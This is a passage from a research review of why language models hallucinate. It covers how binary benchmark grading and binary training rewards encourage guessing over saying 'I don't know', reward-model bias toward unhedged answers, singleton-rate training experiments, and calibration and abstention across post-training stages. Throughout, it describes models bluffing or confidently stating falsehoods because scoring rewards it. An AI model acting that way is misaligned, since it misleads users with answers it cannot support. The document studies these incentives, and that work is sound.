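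Some exams for people also penalise wrong answers. Frary's *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* describes formula scoring, in which examiners subtract a fraction of the number of wrong answers from the number of correct ones. On a question with four choices, a blind guess scores zero on average if the penalty is one third of a mark. A student who can rule out one choice still gains by guessing, and Frary explains that the usual instructions encourage this. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams also penalise errors, according to Kalai and colleagues. The American SAT used to, but the College Board dropped the penalty from 2016, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers* (2014).

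### The open-rubric proposal

Many tests of hallucination already penalise errors, but the instructions given to the model usually don't mention the penalty. A developer therefore has to decide how cautious to make the model without knowing how large the penalty will be. A model that abstains below 50% confidence will do well if each error loses 1 point, but badly if errors lose nothing. The right penalty also depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift.

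Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, which states the penalty for errors in the question itself. The instructions might deduct 3 points for an error and none for abstaining, or they might give credit only for correct answers, in which case the model should make its best guess. A single model can then score best at every penalty level by guessing when errors lose no points and abstaining more as the penalty rises. The researchers call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across penalty levels, without asking the model to state a probability.

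Kalai and colleagues also want these rubrics in the tests that developers already compete on, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench. A separate test is enough to stop a model from starting too many replies with "Certainly", because fixing that habit has little effect on its other scores. But abstaining more often lowers a model's score on every accuracy test, so one more hallucination test would have to outweigh all of them. When they tried open rubrics on four released models, a method for reducing errors improved scores at every penalty they stated, although it lowered accuracy under ordinary grading.

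The proposal to state the penalty for wrong answers in test questions has a weakness, which the paper partly concedes. People seldom tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be, so a test without a stated penalty is closer to ordinary use. A model might learn to abstain when a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't. The categories of correct, wrong and abstaining are also crude for replies that hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant.

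### What ten benchmarks do with "I don't know"

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine give no credit for abstaining. These nine include multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, mathematics tests, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" probably scores lower than an invented answer. The rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Several of the other tests also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept wrong answers, so bluffing scores slightly better than the arithmetic implies.

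Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly and gave its confidence as 0% each time would have a calibration error of zero.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and one of the leaderboards, the Open LLM Leaderboard, stopped updating in 2025. HELM, the framework behind another leaderboard, contains hundreds of evaluations, some of which accept "I don't know". Still, Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, found no credit for abstaining in four other well-known benchmarks, and the most prominent benchmarks of the time generally seem to have given none.

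A more serious difficulty is that most of the ten benchmarks test reasoning, mathematics, programming or following instructions, and hardly any cover arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If models invent birthdays because they were developed for these tests, a habit of guessing must spread from one kind of question to another. SimpleQA does cover obscure facts, and developers often quote its accuracy score, but it is not one of the ten.

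### Three routes from scores to behaviour

Binary grading can affect what users see only if it influences training or the choice of which model to release. It could do so in at least two ways. People's preferences can also produce similar behaviour without any binary grading.

**Binary rewards in training.** In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and the result becomes the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many such systems use only rewards of 0 and 1, to make the checker harder to exploit. If "I don't know" gets 0, Observation 1 applies to the training itself.

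A common training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows that when the model chooses between two kinds of response, the average push towards one is proportional to the difference in their expected rewards. The push is also strongest when the model is evenly split between the two. Suppose a model answers a question in four of eight samples and abstains in the other four. If one answer is correct, the group's average is 1/8, so GRPO reinforces the correct answer and discourages the other seven responses, including the abstentions. If all four answers are wrong, every response scores 0 and nothing changes.

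Binary rewards do seem to have this effect in experiments. *TruthRL* (2025) and *KARL* (2026) both report that such rewards almost eliminated abstention. But training rewards are separate from public benchmarks, and developers can change one without changing the other. The two coincide only when a benchmark also supplies training questions, as Ravikumar notes of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

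Training on people's preferences usually relies on a reward model, which learns to predict those preferences. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers that differed only in whether they began with an expression of doubt. When the answer was wrong, all five significantly preferred the version without doubt. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

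Such a reward model would encourage overconfidence even if every benchmark gave credit for abstaining. The experiment tested hedged answers, though, and a reward model might score a plain "I don't know" differently. Naboulsi found a similar effect with citations. A preference model trained only on citations' surface features, not on whether the sources existed, preferred post-trained models' output 86% of the time, largely because it contained more citations.

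Developers may try many mixtures of data and training methods and keep those with the best benchmark scores. If the score counts only correct answers, a method that replaces 100 wrong answers and 10 correct ones with abstentions will score lower. The benchmark then influences the released model even if it was never used as a reward in training.

Kalai and colleagues argue for this last route in Nature. It also fits OpenAI's post, in which the company concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but says that accuracy-only scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess.

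Their evidence shows that the incentive exists, but not how developers respond to it. Companies publish results on many of these benchmarks, and Stanford's AI Index found that hallucination benchmarks were not widely used. Neither fact shows that a company rejected a more truthful model because it was less accurate. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which was more cautious than o4-mini but slightly less accurate on SimpleQA. The lower accuracy on that test evidently did not prevent the release, although the newer model may have scored better on other tests.

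Kalai and colleagues assume more about binary rewards in training than they show. In a December 2025 talk on this work, Santosh Vempala observed that current evaluations are binary and concluded that post-training penalises "I don't know" as much as errors. The conclusion may be true of many training runs, but it doesn't follow from how benchmarks work, and he offered no evidence for it in the talk. Chris Hay, an IBM engineer quoted in the company's online magazine, IBM Think, explicitly claimed both that reinforcement learning rewards guessing and that external benchmarks push companies to maximise accuracy. Kalai and colleagues make almost no use of the preference for confident answers in their argument, and they mention learning from human feedback mainly as something that reduces hallucination.

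### Whether a model can tell when to abstain

Rewarding a model for abstaining helps only if it can tell, at least roughly, which questions it will get wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, deny that language models can do this. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, must always produce a continuation, and that its probabilities reflect how common a pattern of words is, not whether a statement is true. On their view, better scoring could only teach a model to write "I don't know" in contexts where its training text suggests those words. They propose an external system that checks each claim and forces the model to abstain when the check fails.

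The first part of this objection is mistaken, because "I don't know" is a continuation, and some models produce it often. The claim about probabilities is harder to dismiss, but a model can abstain usefully if it has some internal signal that differs, on average, when its answer is wrong, even if it has no concept of truth. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that one model that received credit for abstaining in training later abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. An external checker may well prevent more errors, but incentives could still prevent some.

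OpenAI adds in its post that it can be easier for a model to recognize its limits than to answer correctly. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in that language, whereas a model that has learned a little has to judge whether that is enough to answer.

### How much a guess is worth

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing beats abstaining under binary grading, but they don't compare how much guessing gains on different kinds of questions. The comparison below is an inference from their scoring rule, and nobody has measured it directly.

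A blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, or about 0.003. A blind choice among four options earns 0.25. If a model knows enough to narrow the answer down to two equally likely candidates, a guess earns 0.5. So the incentive to guess is about 90 times as large for the four-way choice as for the birthday, and about 180 times as large for the two-way choice.

On a test with 1,000 questions about birthdays the model never saw, guessing every time would add fewer than three correct answers, or about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. For a model that gets half of 1,000 questions right, the margin of error from the choice of questions is about three points either way. A developer choosing between models by their scores would hardly notice the gain.

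The theorem for arbitrary facts depends on the number of possible answers in the opposite way. One of the terms subtracted in its lower bound is 2 divided by the number of wrong answers. As the number of wrong answers grows, this term shrinks and a blind guess is less likely to be right.

| Type of question | Value of a blind guess | Amount subtracted from the lower bound | Chance that at least one of eight independent guesses is correct |
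|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 0.50 | 2.00 | more than 99% |
| Four options | 0.25 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Birthday | 0.003 | 0.005 | 2% |

With two options, the subtracted amount exceeds any possible singleton rate, so this theorem does not show that a model must make any errors, and Kalai and colleagues need a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions. With birthdays, which have hundreds of possible answers, the subtraction barely lowers the bound. The incentive to guess is therefore weakest on the arbitrary facts for which the lower bound is strongest.

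As the last column of the table shows, eight random guesses at a birthday will all be wrong about 98% of the time. In reinforcement learning with binary rewards, all eight then score zero, and GRPO gets no signal from the rewards to change the model. Any abstentions among the eight would also score zero, so on such questions binary rewards usually teach the model neither to guess nor to stop guessing. This favours the weaker version of the grading argument, that binary grading preserves the base model's existing habit of guessing.

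On real questions, the value of a guess often falls between these cases. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA, it answered an additional 62% of the questions and its accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points. Each extra attempt therefore added about 0.09 of a point on average, which is over 30 times the value of a blind guess at a birthday but well below the value of a blind guess among four choices.

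If a method for reducing hallucination made a model abstain only on facts it had never seen, accuracy would barely fall, and developers using binary grading would have little reason to reject the method. Accuracy falls more when a method also suppresses answers that had a fair chance of being right. The grading argument is therefore most convincing for facts the model half knows.

In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), even a reward of 0.05 for refusing led a model to refuse 99.9% of the time when reinforcement learning began without preparatory training. *KARL* offers a likely reason. Standard GRPO divides each score by the spread of scores in the group, so in a group of wrong answers and abstentions, any credit for abstaining, however small, gives abstentions a clear advantage. A refusal receives its 0.05 every time, but a guess at a birthday is so rarely right that few groups contain a correct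 answer whose score the division could amplify.

Rewarding guesses on one kind of question might also encourage guesses on others. In one of the small models that Bottman and Oblomkov trained on logic puzzles, an update on one puzzle initially shifted the model's verdicts on other puzzles almost equally, as if they all shared a single bias. If the tendency to answer works the same way, rewards for guessing at mathematics problems could sustain guesses at birthdays. This is a conjecture, because they measured verdicts on puzzles, not abstentions on factual questions. Without this spread, binary rewards can explain little of what actively encourages models to invent birthdays.

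### Predictions that separate the explanations

The two explanations make different predictions. If rare facts are the main cause, a base model's error rate should follow the singleton rate when researchers change only how often each fact appears in its training text. The grading explanation concerns what the model does when it doesn't know a fact. If training has taught the model to consider how likely a guess is to earn credit, it should abstain more on unseen birthdays, where a guess is almost never right, than on four-option multiple-choice questions. If it answers both equally readily, it has probably learned a general habit of answering.

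Naboulsi proposes a related comparison between questions about obscure but real sources and questions for which no source exists. A model can't produce a correct citation in either case, so if lack of knowledge is the only cause, it should invent citations at similar rates in both. Naboulsi expects the rates to differ if reward is responsible, because an honest answer looks different in the two cases. But binary grading gives little reason to expect a difference, since a guess at a sufficiently obscure source is almost as likely to be wrong as a guess at one that doesn't exist.

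Measuring how often a model attempts an answer after each stage of post-training can help identify where its guessing comes from. If the attempt rate jumps during supervised fine-tuning, the example answers are the more likely cause, because nothing has yet rewarded a guess. A jump during preference training would point to raters or reward models, and a jump during reinforcement learning with automatic checks would point to binary rewards. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), for example, measures refusals on unanswerable questions before and after reinforcement learning.

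The most direct test is still to post-train the same base model twice, with different rewards for abstaining. If binary rewards sustain guessing, a model that earns 0.25 for an abstention should stop answering where its chance of being right is below 25%. Its attempt rate should fall while its knowledge gap stays about the same. If Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that models can't tell when they lack an answer, the extra abstentions should replace equal shares of its correct and wrong answers. Early evidence goes against them, since *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy.

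None of these experiments would show whether developers choose models that guess. To find that out, researchers would need companies' records of rejected candidate models. If the grading argument is right, some of those models made fewer errors than the released ones but were rejected because their accuracy was lower.

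## Training experiments in which the frequency of each fact is known

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) is the closest test so far of whether a model's error rate follows the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns, of the University of Pennsylvania, had no part in the theorem, but their paper's two listed reviewers have the same initials and employers as Kalai and Vempala.

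### Varying the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which generate each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. Each training example listed six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. To vary the singleton rate, they copied each example a random number of times, following a Pareto distribution, so that a few examples had a great many copies and most had few. They then drew 10,000 training examples from all the copies. By changing the distribution's shape, they could produce training sets with almost no singletons or almost entirely singletons.

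Each trained model then wrote 10,000 examples, and any that didn't match a true example counted as a hallucination. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of training examples that were singletons, from about 0% when none were to about 50% when all were.

Because Miao and Kearns had built the source of the data, they knew every fact's true frequency and could measure miscalibration almost exactly as the theorem defines it. They grouped statements to which the model gave probabilities within about 10% of each other. For each statement, they found the difference between the model's probability and the average true frequency of the statement's group. Miscalibration is half the sum of these differences, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and can't exceed 1.

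Miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. The theorem's lower bound is roughly the singleton rate minus miscalibration, so a perfectly calibrated model trained only on singletons would hallucinate nearly all the time. The bigram models hallucinated about half the time, so by the theorem their miscalibration must have been at least about 0.5.

This experiment tests whether trained models are calibrated enough for the theorem to matter. It doesn't test the theorem, because a proven inequality can't fail while its assumptions hold. The models were calibrated enough for hallucination to rise with the singleton rate, but not enough for the two rates to be equal. Miao and Kearns don't offer a formula for the slope, because they found that it varied a good deal with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

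Bigram models also make errors unrelated to rarity. They predict the year from the genre alone, so they can easily give one drama the year of another. Models that used more of the preceding text hallucinated less, although the overall pattern was the same.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned older language models, two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's name, birth date, home town, college, degree subject, job title and employer. The training sets had 10,000 examples each, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models learned faster, hallucinated less and completed more prompts correctly when there were fewer singletons.

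But the training sets also differed in how many different biographies they contained. At a singleton rate of 99.8%, 10,000 examples contain almost 10,000 different biographies. At 15.5%, they contain at most 5,775, because every biography that isn't a singleton appears at least twice. Models trained on few singletons therefore had much less to memorise, and some of their advantage may reflect limited memory instead of missing mass.

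### Repeating examples to lower hallucination

The theorem allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less, and Miao and Kearns tried to use this by repeating a random selection of the training examples. The repeats provide no information about facts missing from the training data, so the missing mass stays the same. But the model gives more probability to the repeated facts and less to everything else, including falsehoods.

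In some of the bigram experiments, giving extra weight to about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate. Giving every example the same extra weight had no effect, because it left their proportions unchanged.

In the best-known result, Miao and Kearns trained T5-Small on biographies with a singleton rate of 27.65%. They trained it normally for the first two thirds of the run, then showed it 5% of the biographies ten times each. Its hallucination rate fell by about 40%, and its accuracy on prompts stayed roughly the same. Without the repeats, accuracy would have kept improving slowly while hallucination stayed high, so the method sacrifices some accuracy. It also requires more computing. Miao and Kearns report reductions in hallucination of up to 38% with 1.5 times the usual computing, and up to 62% with 2.5 times.

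In GPT-2, repeating examples at the end of training raised the hallucination rate, and repeating them at the start lowered it by only 8–10%. Doing both made little difference in any of the four models. Like most current chatbots, GPT-2 is a decoder-only model, whereas T5 has a separate component for reading its input. The 40% reduction is therefore weak evidence about the models people use today.

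The hallucination rate in these experiments also covers only what a model writes without a prompt. A model could score well by repeatedly producing the same few true biographies, which would not help someone who asks about anyone else. Miao and Kearns warn that repeated facts could appear too often in a model's output, and they compare this risk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude altered so that it kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. They suspect that repeating only singletons would work better than repeating random examples, but they did not test this.

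Developers don't know the true frequency of facts in the world, so they can't calculate the theorem's miscalibration term. Miao and Kearns propose a second bound that compares the model with the training sample instead. In the bigram experiments, miscalibration measured this way closely tracked true miscalibration. But the new bound can't hold for every model. A model that only repeats its training examples matches the sample perfectly, so the bound implies that it hallucinates at about the singleton rate, even though it makes no new statements. The bound probably fails because the groups of statements depend on the model, which has already been fitted to the same sample. Comparing the model with text held back from training would avoid the problem.

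### Singletons in scientific training data

Uzunoglu and colleagues, who extended the theorem to allow for discoveries, also fine-tuned two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on two collections of scientific data. One was the Materials Project, a database of materials and their properties. The other was a set of DNA sequences, each 200 letters long, with measurements of their activity in three types of cell. The researchers built training sets with singleton rates from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points, rather than measuring the rates in an existing corpus.

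Their singletons are also materials and DNA sequences rather than facts in the usual sense. A material counts as a singleton if no other training example contains the same set of chemical elements. Water and hydrogen peroxide, which both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, would count as two appearances of one item. A DNA sequence is a singleton if it shares no more than 150 letters with any other example. The experiments therefore vary how sparsely the training examples cover a field more than how often the model sees the same fact.

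The main measure was discovery, meaning the model produced the exact formula or DNA edit on record for an example outside its training set. The materials test used formulas added to the database after the training data ended. Discoveries rose steadily with the singleton rate in both fields. With 16 attempts per question, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the new materials when the training set had no singletons and 27.8% when it had only singletons.

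Uzunoglu and colleagues also measured falsehoods, but only for materials, and the result depended on the test questions:

- On materials from the training set itself, a higher singleton rate led to more false formulas. No discoveries were possible here, because the model had already seen every correct answer.
- On unseen materials from the same version of the database, discoveries and false formulas both increased.
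- On materials added to the database later, 98–99% of the model's output was new at every singleton rate. As discoveries rose, false formulas became slightly less common.

The results from the original database fit the missing-mass account, in which a model trained on more singletons gives more probability to things absent from its training data. The later materials came from a noticeably different mix of elements, and the theorem doesn't apply to a source that has changed.

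A higher singleton rate usually means more distinct items, so this study also includes an experiment that holds the number of distinct items fixed. Every training set had 10,000 examples covering 5,000 combinations of elements. At a singleton rate of zero, each combination appeared twice. At 40%, 4,000 combinations appeared once and the other 1,000 appeared six times each. Discoveries still rose with the singleton rate. But the study reports only discoveries for this experiment, so the experiment doesn't establish that singletons increase falsehoods when the number of distinct items stays the same.

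### Models trained from scratch on invented people

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a lot from other text. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They assigned each person's birthplace, employer and other details at random, so no detail could be inferred from another. They tested the models on sentences worded differently from those in training.

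The models learned in three phases. They soon learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Their performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the best level possible using only these overall frequencies and no information about individuals. Finally, they began to learn which details belonged to which person. The flat phase lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which suggests that a model must see a person several times before it can learn that the person's details are fixed.

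During the flat phase, the models behaved much like the calibrated model in the theorem. When asked where someone absent from the training data was born, they spread their probability over many cities according to how common each one was. But as soon as they began to learn about individuals, they also became overconfident about people they had never seen. Their confidence was lower than for people in the training data, but still much higher than it should have been.

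The theorem doesn't predict this overconfidence, because it covers only the total probability a model gives to falsehoods, not how much of it goes to one wrong city. The design of the experiment may partly explain the overconfidence. All the biographies came from a fixed population, so after a while the training data contained no new names, and training could not penalise the models for overconfidence about unfamiliar people. Real text keeps introducing new people, and an experiment that did the same could show whether the overconfidence persists.

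Limited memory can also cause false answers when rarity isn't the problem. Guo and Li trained very small networks, one with only 15,145 parameters, to distinguish random strings designated as facts from other random strings. As their theory predicts, the networks gave some non-facts the same high confidence as facts. A rise in hallucination as facts become rarer is therefore good evidence for the rare-facts explanation only if the amount to memorise stays the same.

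### Counting facts in real training text

Researchers can count how often real facts appear in a model's training text if its developers publish that text. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on English Wikipedia and counted the sentences that named both the subject and the object of each fact, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer. The models then had to choose the right object from a list. They got 26–33% of facts right when the count was below 1,024, and 79–89% when it was higher. Larger models did better on the less frequent facts, but not consistently on the frequent ones.

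The researchers also fitted a curve to the results. For a fact that appears x times, the chance of a correct answer is:

accuracy = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α

The exponent α measures how efficiently a model learns, and the best of the eight had an α of 0.12. For that model, the curve gives an accuracy of 12% for facts with no matching sentence, 19% for facts with one, and 49% for facts with a hundred. The fit is rough. The curve gives 62% for facts with a thousand matching sentences, but the model got 85% of the most frequent facts right. Even so, the curve suggests that these models are only slightly more accurate on facts with one matching sentence than on facts with none. The theorem's lower bound comes from errors on unseen facts, so models that also fail on most facts seen once or twice will make many more errors than the lower bound.

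In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked the people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia, including many references such as "the team" or "his hometown", and trained 12 models on the text. The number of passages that mention both the subject of a question and its answer predicted accuracy better than the number that mention either alone, or than how often people visit the subject's page. The type of fact also matters. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), the open model OLMo 2 13B recognised 34% of marriages in one set of questions even when the less famous spouse had fewer than 1,000 mentions, but under 8% of twinned towns when the less famous town had at least 10,000.

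The developers of most commercial models don't publish their training text, so researchers estimate how often a fact appears in it. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 scientific papers, and used citations to estimate how often each paper appears in training text. They checked this measure against two open training corpora, in which papers with few citations hardly ever appeared. For papers with at most two citations, over 98% of the names in the true and generated lists combined had no match in the other list. For the most cited papers, the figure was about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. Each doubling of citations lowered the odds of an error by about a third.

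*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked language models for references on 24 topics and counted the scholarly works on each topic. Across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, a formula based on model size and this count explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references. But a topic with more publications has both more facts to learn and more mentions of each fact, and the paper acknowledges that its count can't separate the two.

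These studies provide strong evidence that both small models and large, released ones know frequent facts better than rare ones. But most of the studies mainly measure this gap in knowledge. Zhong and colleagues' prompt required a list of names, with no option to abstain, and GPT-4o could often pick the right list out of four even for papers it got wrong. Zhong and colleagues leave open how many of the errors would become abstentions if the models could answer "unknown".

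### The singleton rate of real pretraining text

Nobody appears to have measured the singleton rate for facts in a full pretraining corpus, so the theorem's lower bound has no known value for any deployed model. The 20% in the birthday example is an illustration, and all the rates in the training experiments come from data that researchers arranged.

The nearest available figures are for entities. Gottesman and colleagues found about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities in English Wikipedia, an average of over 50 mentions each. But we can't tell from an average how many entities appear only once, and facts can be much rarer than the entities they concern. Wikipedia may mention a person a hundred times but give their birthday only once. The text is also tiny by current standards, with about 0.09% as many tokens (words or parts of words) as OLMo 2's training text.

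The singleton rate for facts would be hard to measure even with all the training text at hand. *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses invented facts for this reason. The standard search tool for open corpora finds only exact strings, and *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that a different quotation mark or line break is enough to hide a copy. The tool's index for OLMo 2 also omits the last stage of pretraining. Missed copies can raise the estimated singleton rate by making a fact that appears twice look like a singleton, or lower it by making a true singleton look unseen.

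Some studies also exclude the facts most relevant to the theorem. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts mentions in the training text of OLMo 2 and Pythia, but drops every case with a count of zero because the counting method may have missed a mention.

Even with an accurate singleton rate, we couldn't tell how much of a finished chatbot's error comes from rare facts. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) kept frequency at zero by inventing more than 60,000 plausible terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarding any that appeared in a corpus of over two trillion tokens. No model can know anything about these terms, so a model's error rate depends entirely on how often it answers anyway. Among six widely used, post-trained open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B gave an answer 7.3% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 73.3%, a tenfold difference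 that the frequency of the facts can't explain.

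## The same model before and after post-training

Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at several points in its training. All the checkpoints of one model share the same pretraining, so if a later one states more falsehoods than the base model, something in post-training caused the increase. But each stage of post-training changes both the data and the training method, so comparing checkpoints is more useful for finding the stage where a change occurred than for explaining why it occurred.

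### Calibration over words and over meanings

The best-known comparison is a pair of plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023, which showed that the model was less well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after reinforcement learning. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so these plots only test whether the model's probabilities for the next word are accurate. A chatbot asked for a birthday replies with a phrase or a sentence, and it can word the same date in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether models are also calibrated over meanings. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped the ones that meant the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for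 example, its most common answer is right 70% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%.

More than 650 of these evaluations tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia questions, mathematics problems and SimpleQA. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones were as well calibrated as the large ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and these were usually overconfident.

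This explanation extends the earlier argument that pretraining removes easily corrected errors in a model's probabilities. A model can correct its confidence in the meaning of an answer only if it has some information, before it writes the first word, about how its answers would divide among different meanings. When a base model writes out its reasoning on a mathematics problem, it usually can't predict the result in advance, and its confidence is poorly calibrated. The model is underconfident, because its most common answer is nearly always right but makes up far less than 100% of the sampled answers.

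These results support the calibration assumption behind the rare-facts theorem, although they use a slightly different measure of calibration. The theorem's δ compares total probabilities at a single threshold, over everything the model might write, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence in one answer per question, on particular sets of questions.

A model can lose calibration and still make fewer errors. Suppose a base model gives a probability of 40% to one date and 10% to each of six others, and that these probabilities are accurate. If the model samples its answer from them, it will be right 22% of the time (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²). If post-training then makes it always give the most likely date, it will be right 40% of the time, and its error rate will fall from 78% to 60%. But its confidence will be 100%, which is 60 points too high. The GPT-4 plots alone therefore don't show whether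 the finished model stated more falsehoods.

### Which stage damages calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory covers any training that uses cross-entropy loss, including pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers compared three versions of the open model Mistral-7B and found that the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

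*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-4B, which was well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning and less so after DPO or reinforcement learning. The paper's DPO data also show how preference training might discourage abstention. For trivia questions and school mathematics problems, the preferred response was the correct answer and the rejected one was an empty string. Such pairs train a model to answer rather than abstain, and they include no examples where abstaining is preferred to a wrong answer.

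Other studies find that calibration already worsens during supervised fine-tuning. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that fine-tuning on instructions and answers generally made calibration worse. The effect was largest with Alpaca, a dataset with many similar examples, and usually grew with longer training. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models were overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, regardless of the instruction dataset used.

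These findings don't necessarily contradict the theory, which predicts calibration only on questions similar to the training text. In supervised fine-tuning, that text is a fairly small set of example answers, and exam questions may be quite different from it. Whether fine-tuning preserves calibration therefore probably depends on the examples and on how long the training lasts.

The chat format also worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and calibration error by 13.1%, and putting the questions in a chat format added another 2.74% to the error. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the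 same answer from a user.

Reinforcement learning doesn't make every measure of confidence worse. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a reasoning model trained this way was poorly calibrated before it reasoned. But after it finished reasoning, its confidence was a better guide to which answers to trust than that of models trained by other methods.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted confident errors directly in Tülu 3, a series of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. It kept answer length almost constant. Confident errors rose from 0.28% to 1.16% with supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages added more. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, so the paper's explanation, unconstrained optimisation of rewards, does not account for the first increase. As in the birthday example, a model can make more confident errors while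 making fewer errors overall.

### Abstention at each stage

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured abstention in models' responses, which is closer to what users see. It combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine. Asking for the missing detail or pointing out the false premise counts as abstaining. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

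The table gives each Tülu 3 checkpoint's average accuracy on answerable questions and the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained.

| Stage | 8B model: accuracy | 8B model: abstained | 70B model: accuracy | 70B model: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| After DPO | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
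| After reinforcement learning | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

By the end of post-training, both models were more accurate and abstained more often when they should have. This is evidence against the stronger form of the grading argument, at least for these questions. But on questions with missing details, the 8B model abstained less after post-training than before, with a sharp drop during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning examples included too few questions of this type.

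The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatic checks, is the most relevant to grading. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that it harms abstention, but these averages drop by only one or two percentage points, and there was only one training run at each model size.

Abstention fell much further in models fine-tuned to reason at length. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 66% for the Llama model it was made from. s1.1 abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for the original Qwen model. Both reasoning models were slightly more accurate than the original models. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain.

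Developers made both models that show these large drops by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, so the drops may not be a direct effect of right-or-wrong rewards. DeepSeek-R1 had itself been through reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and the two models may have copied behavior that those rewards produced. They may also have learned that a long piece of reasoning ends in an answer, because nearly all their training examples did.

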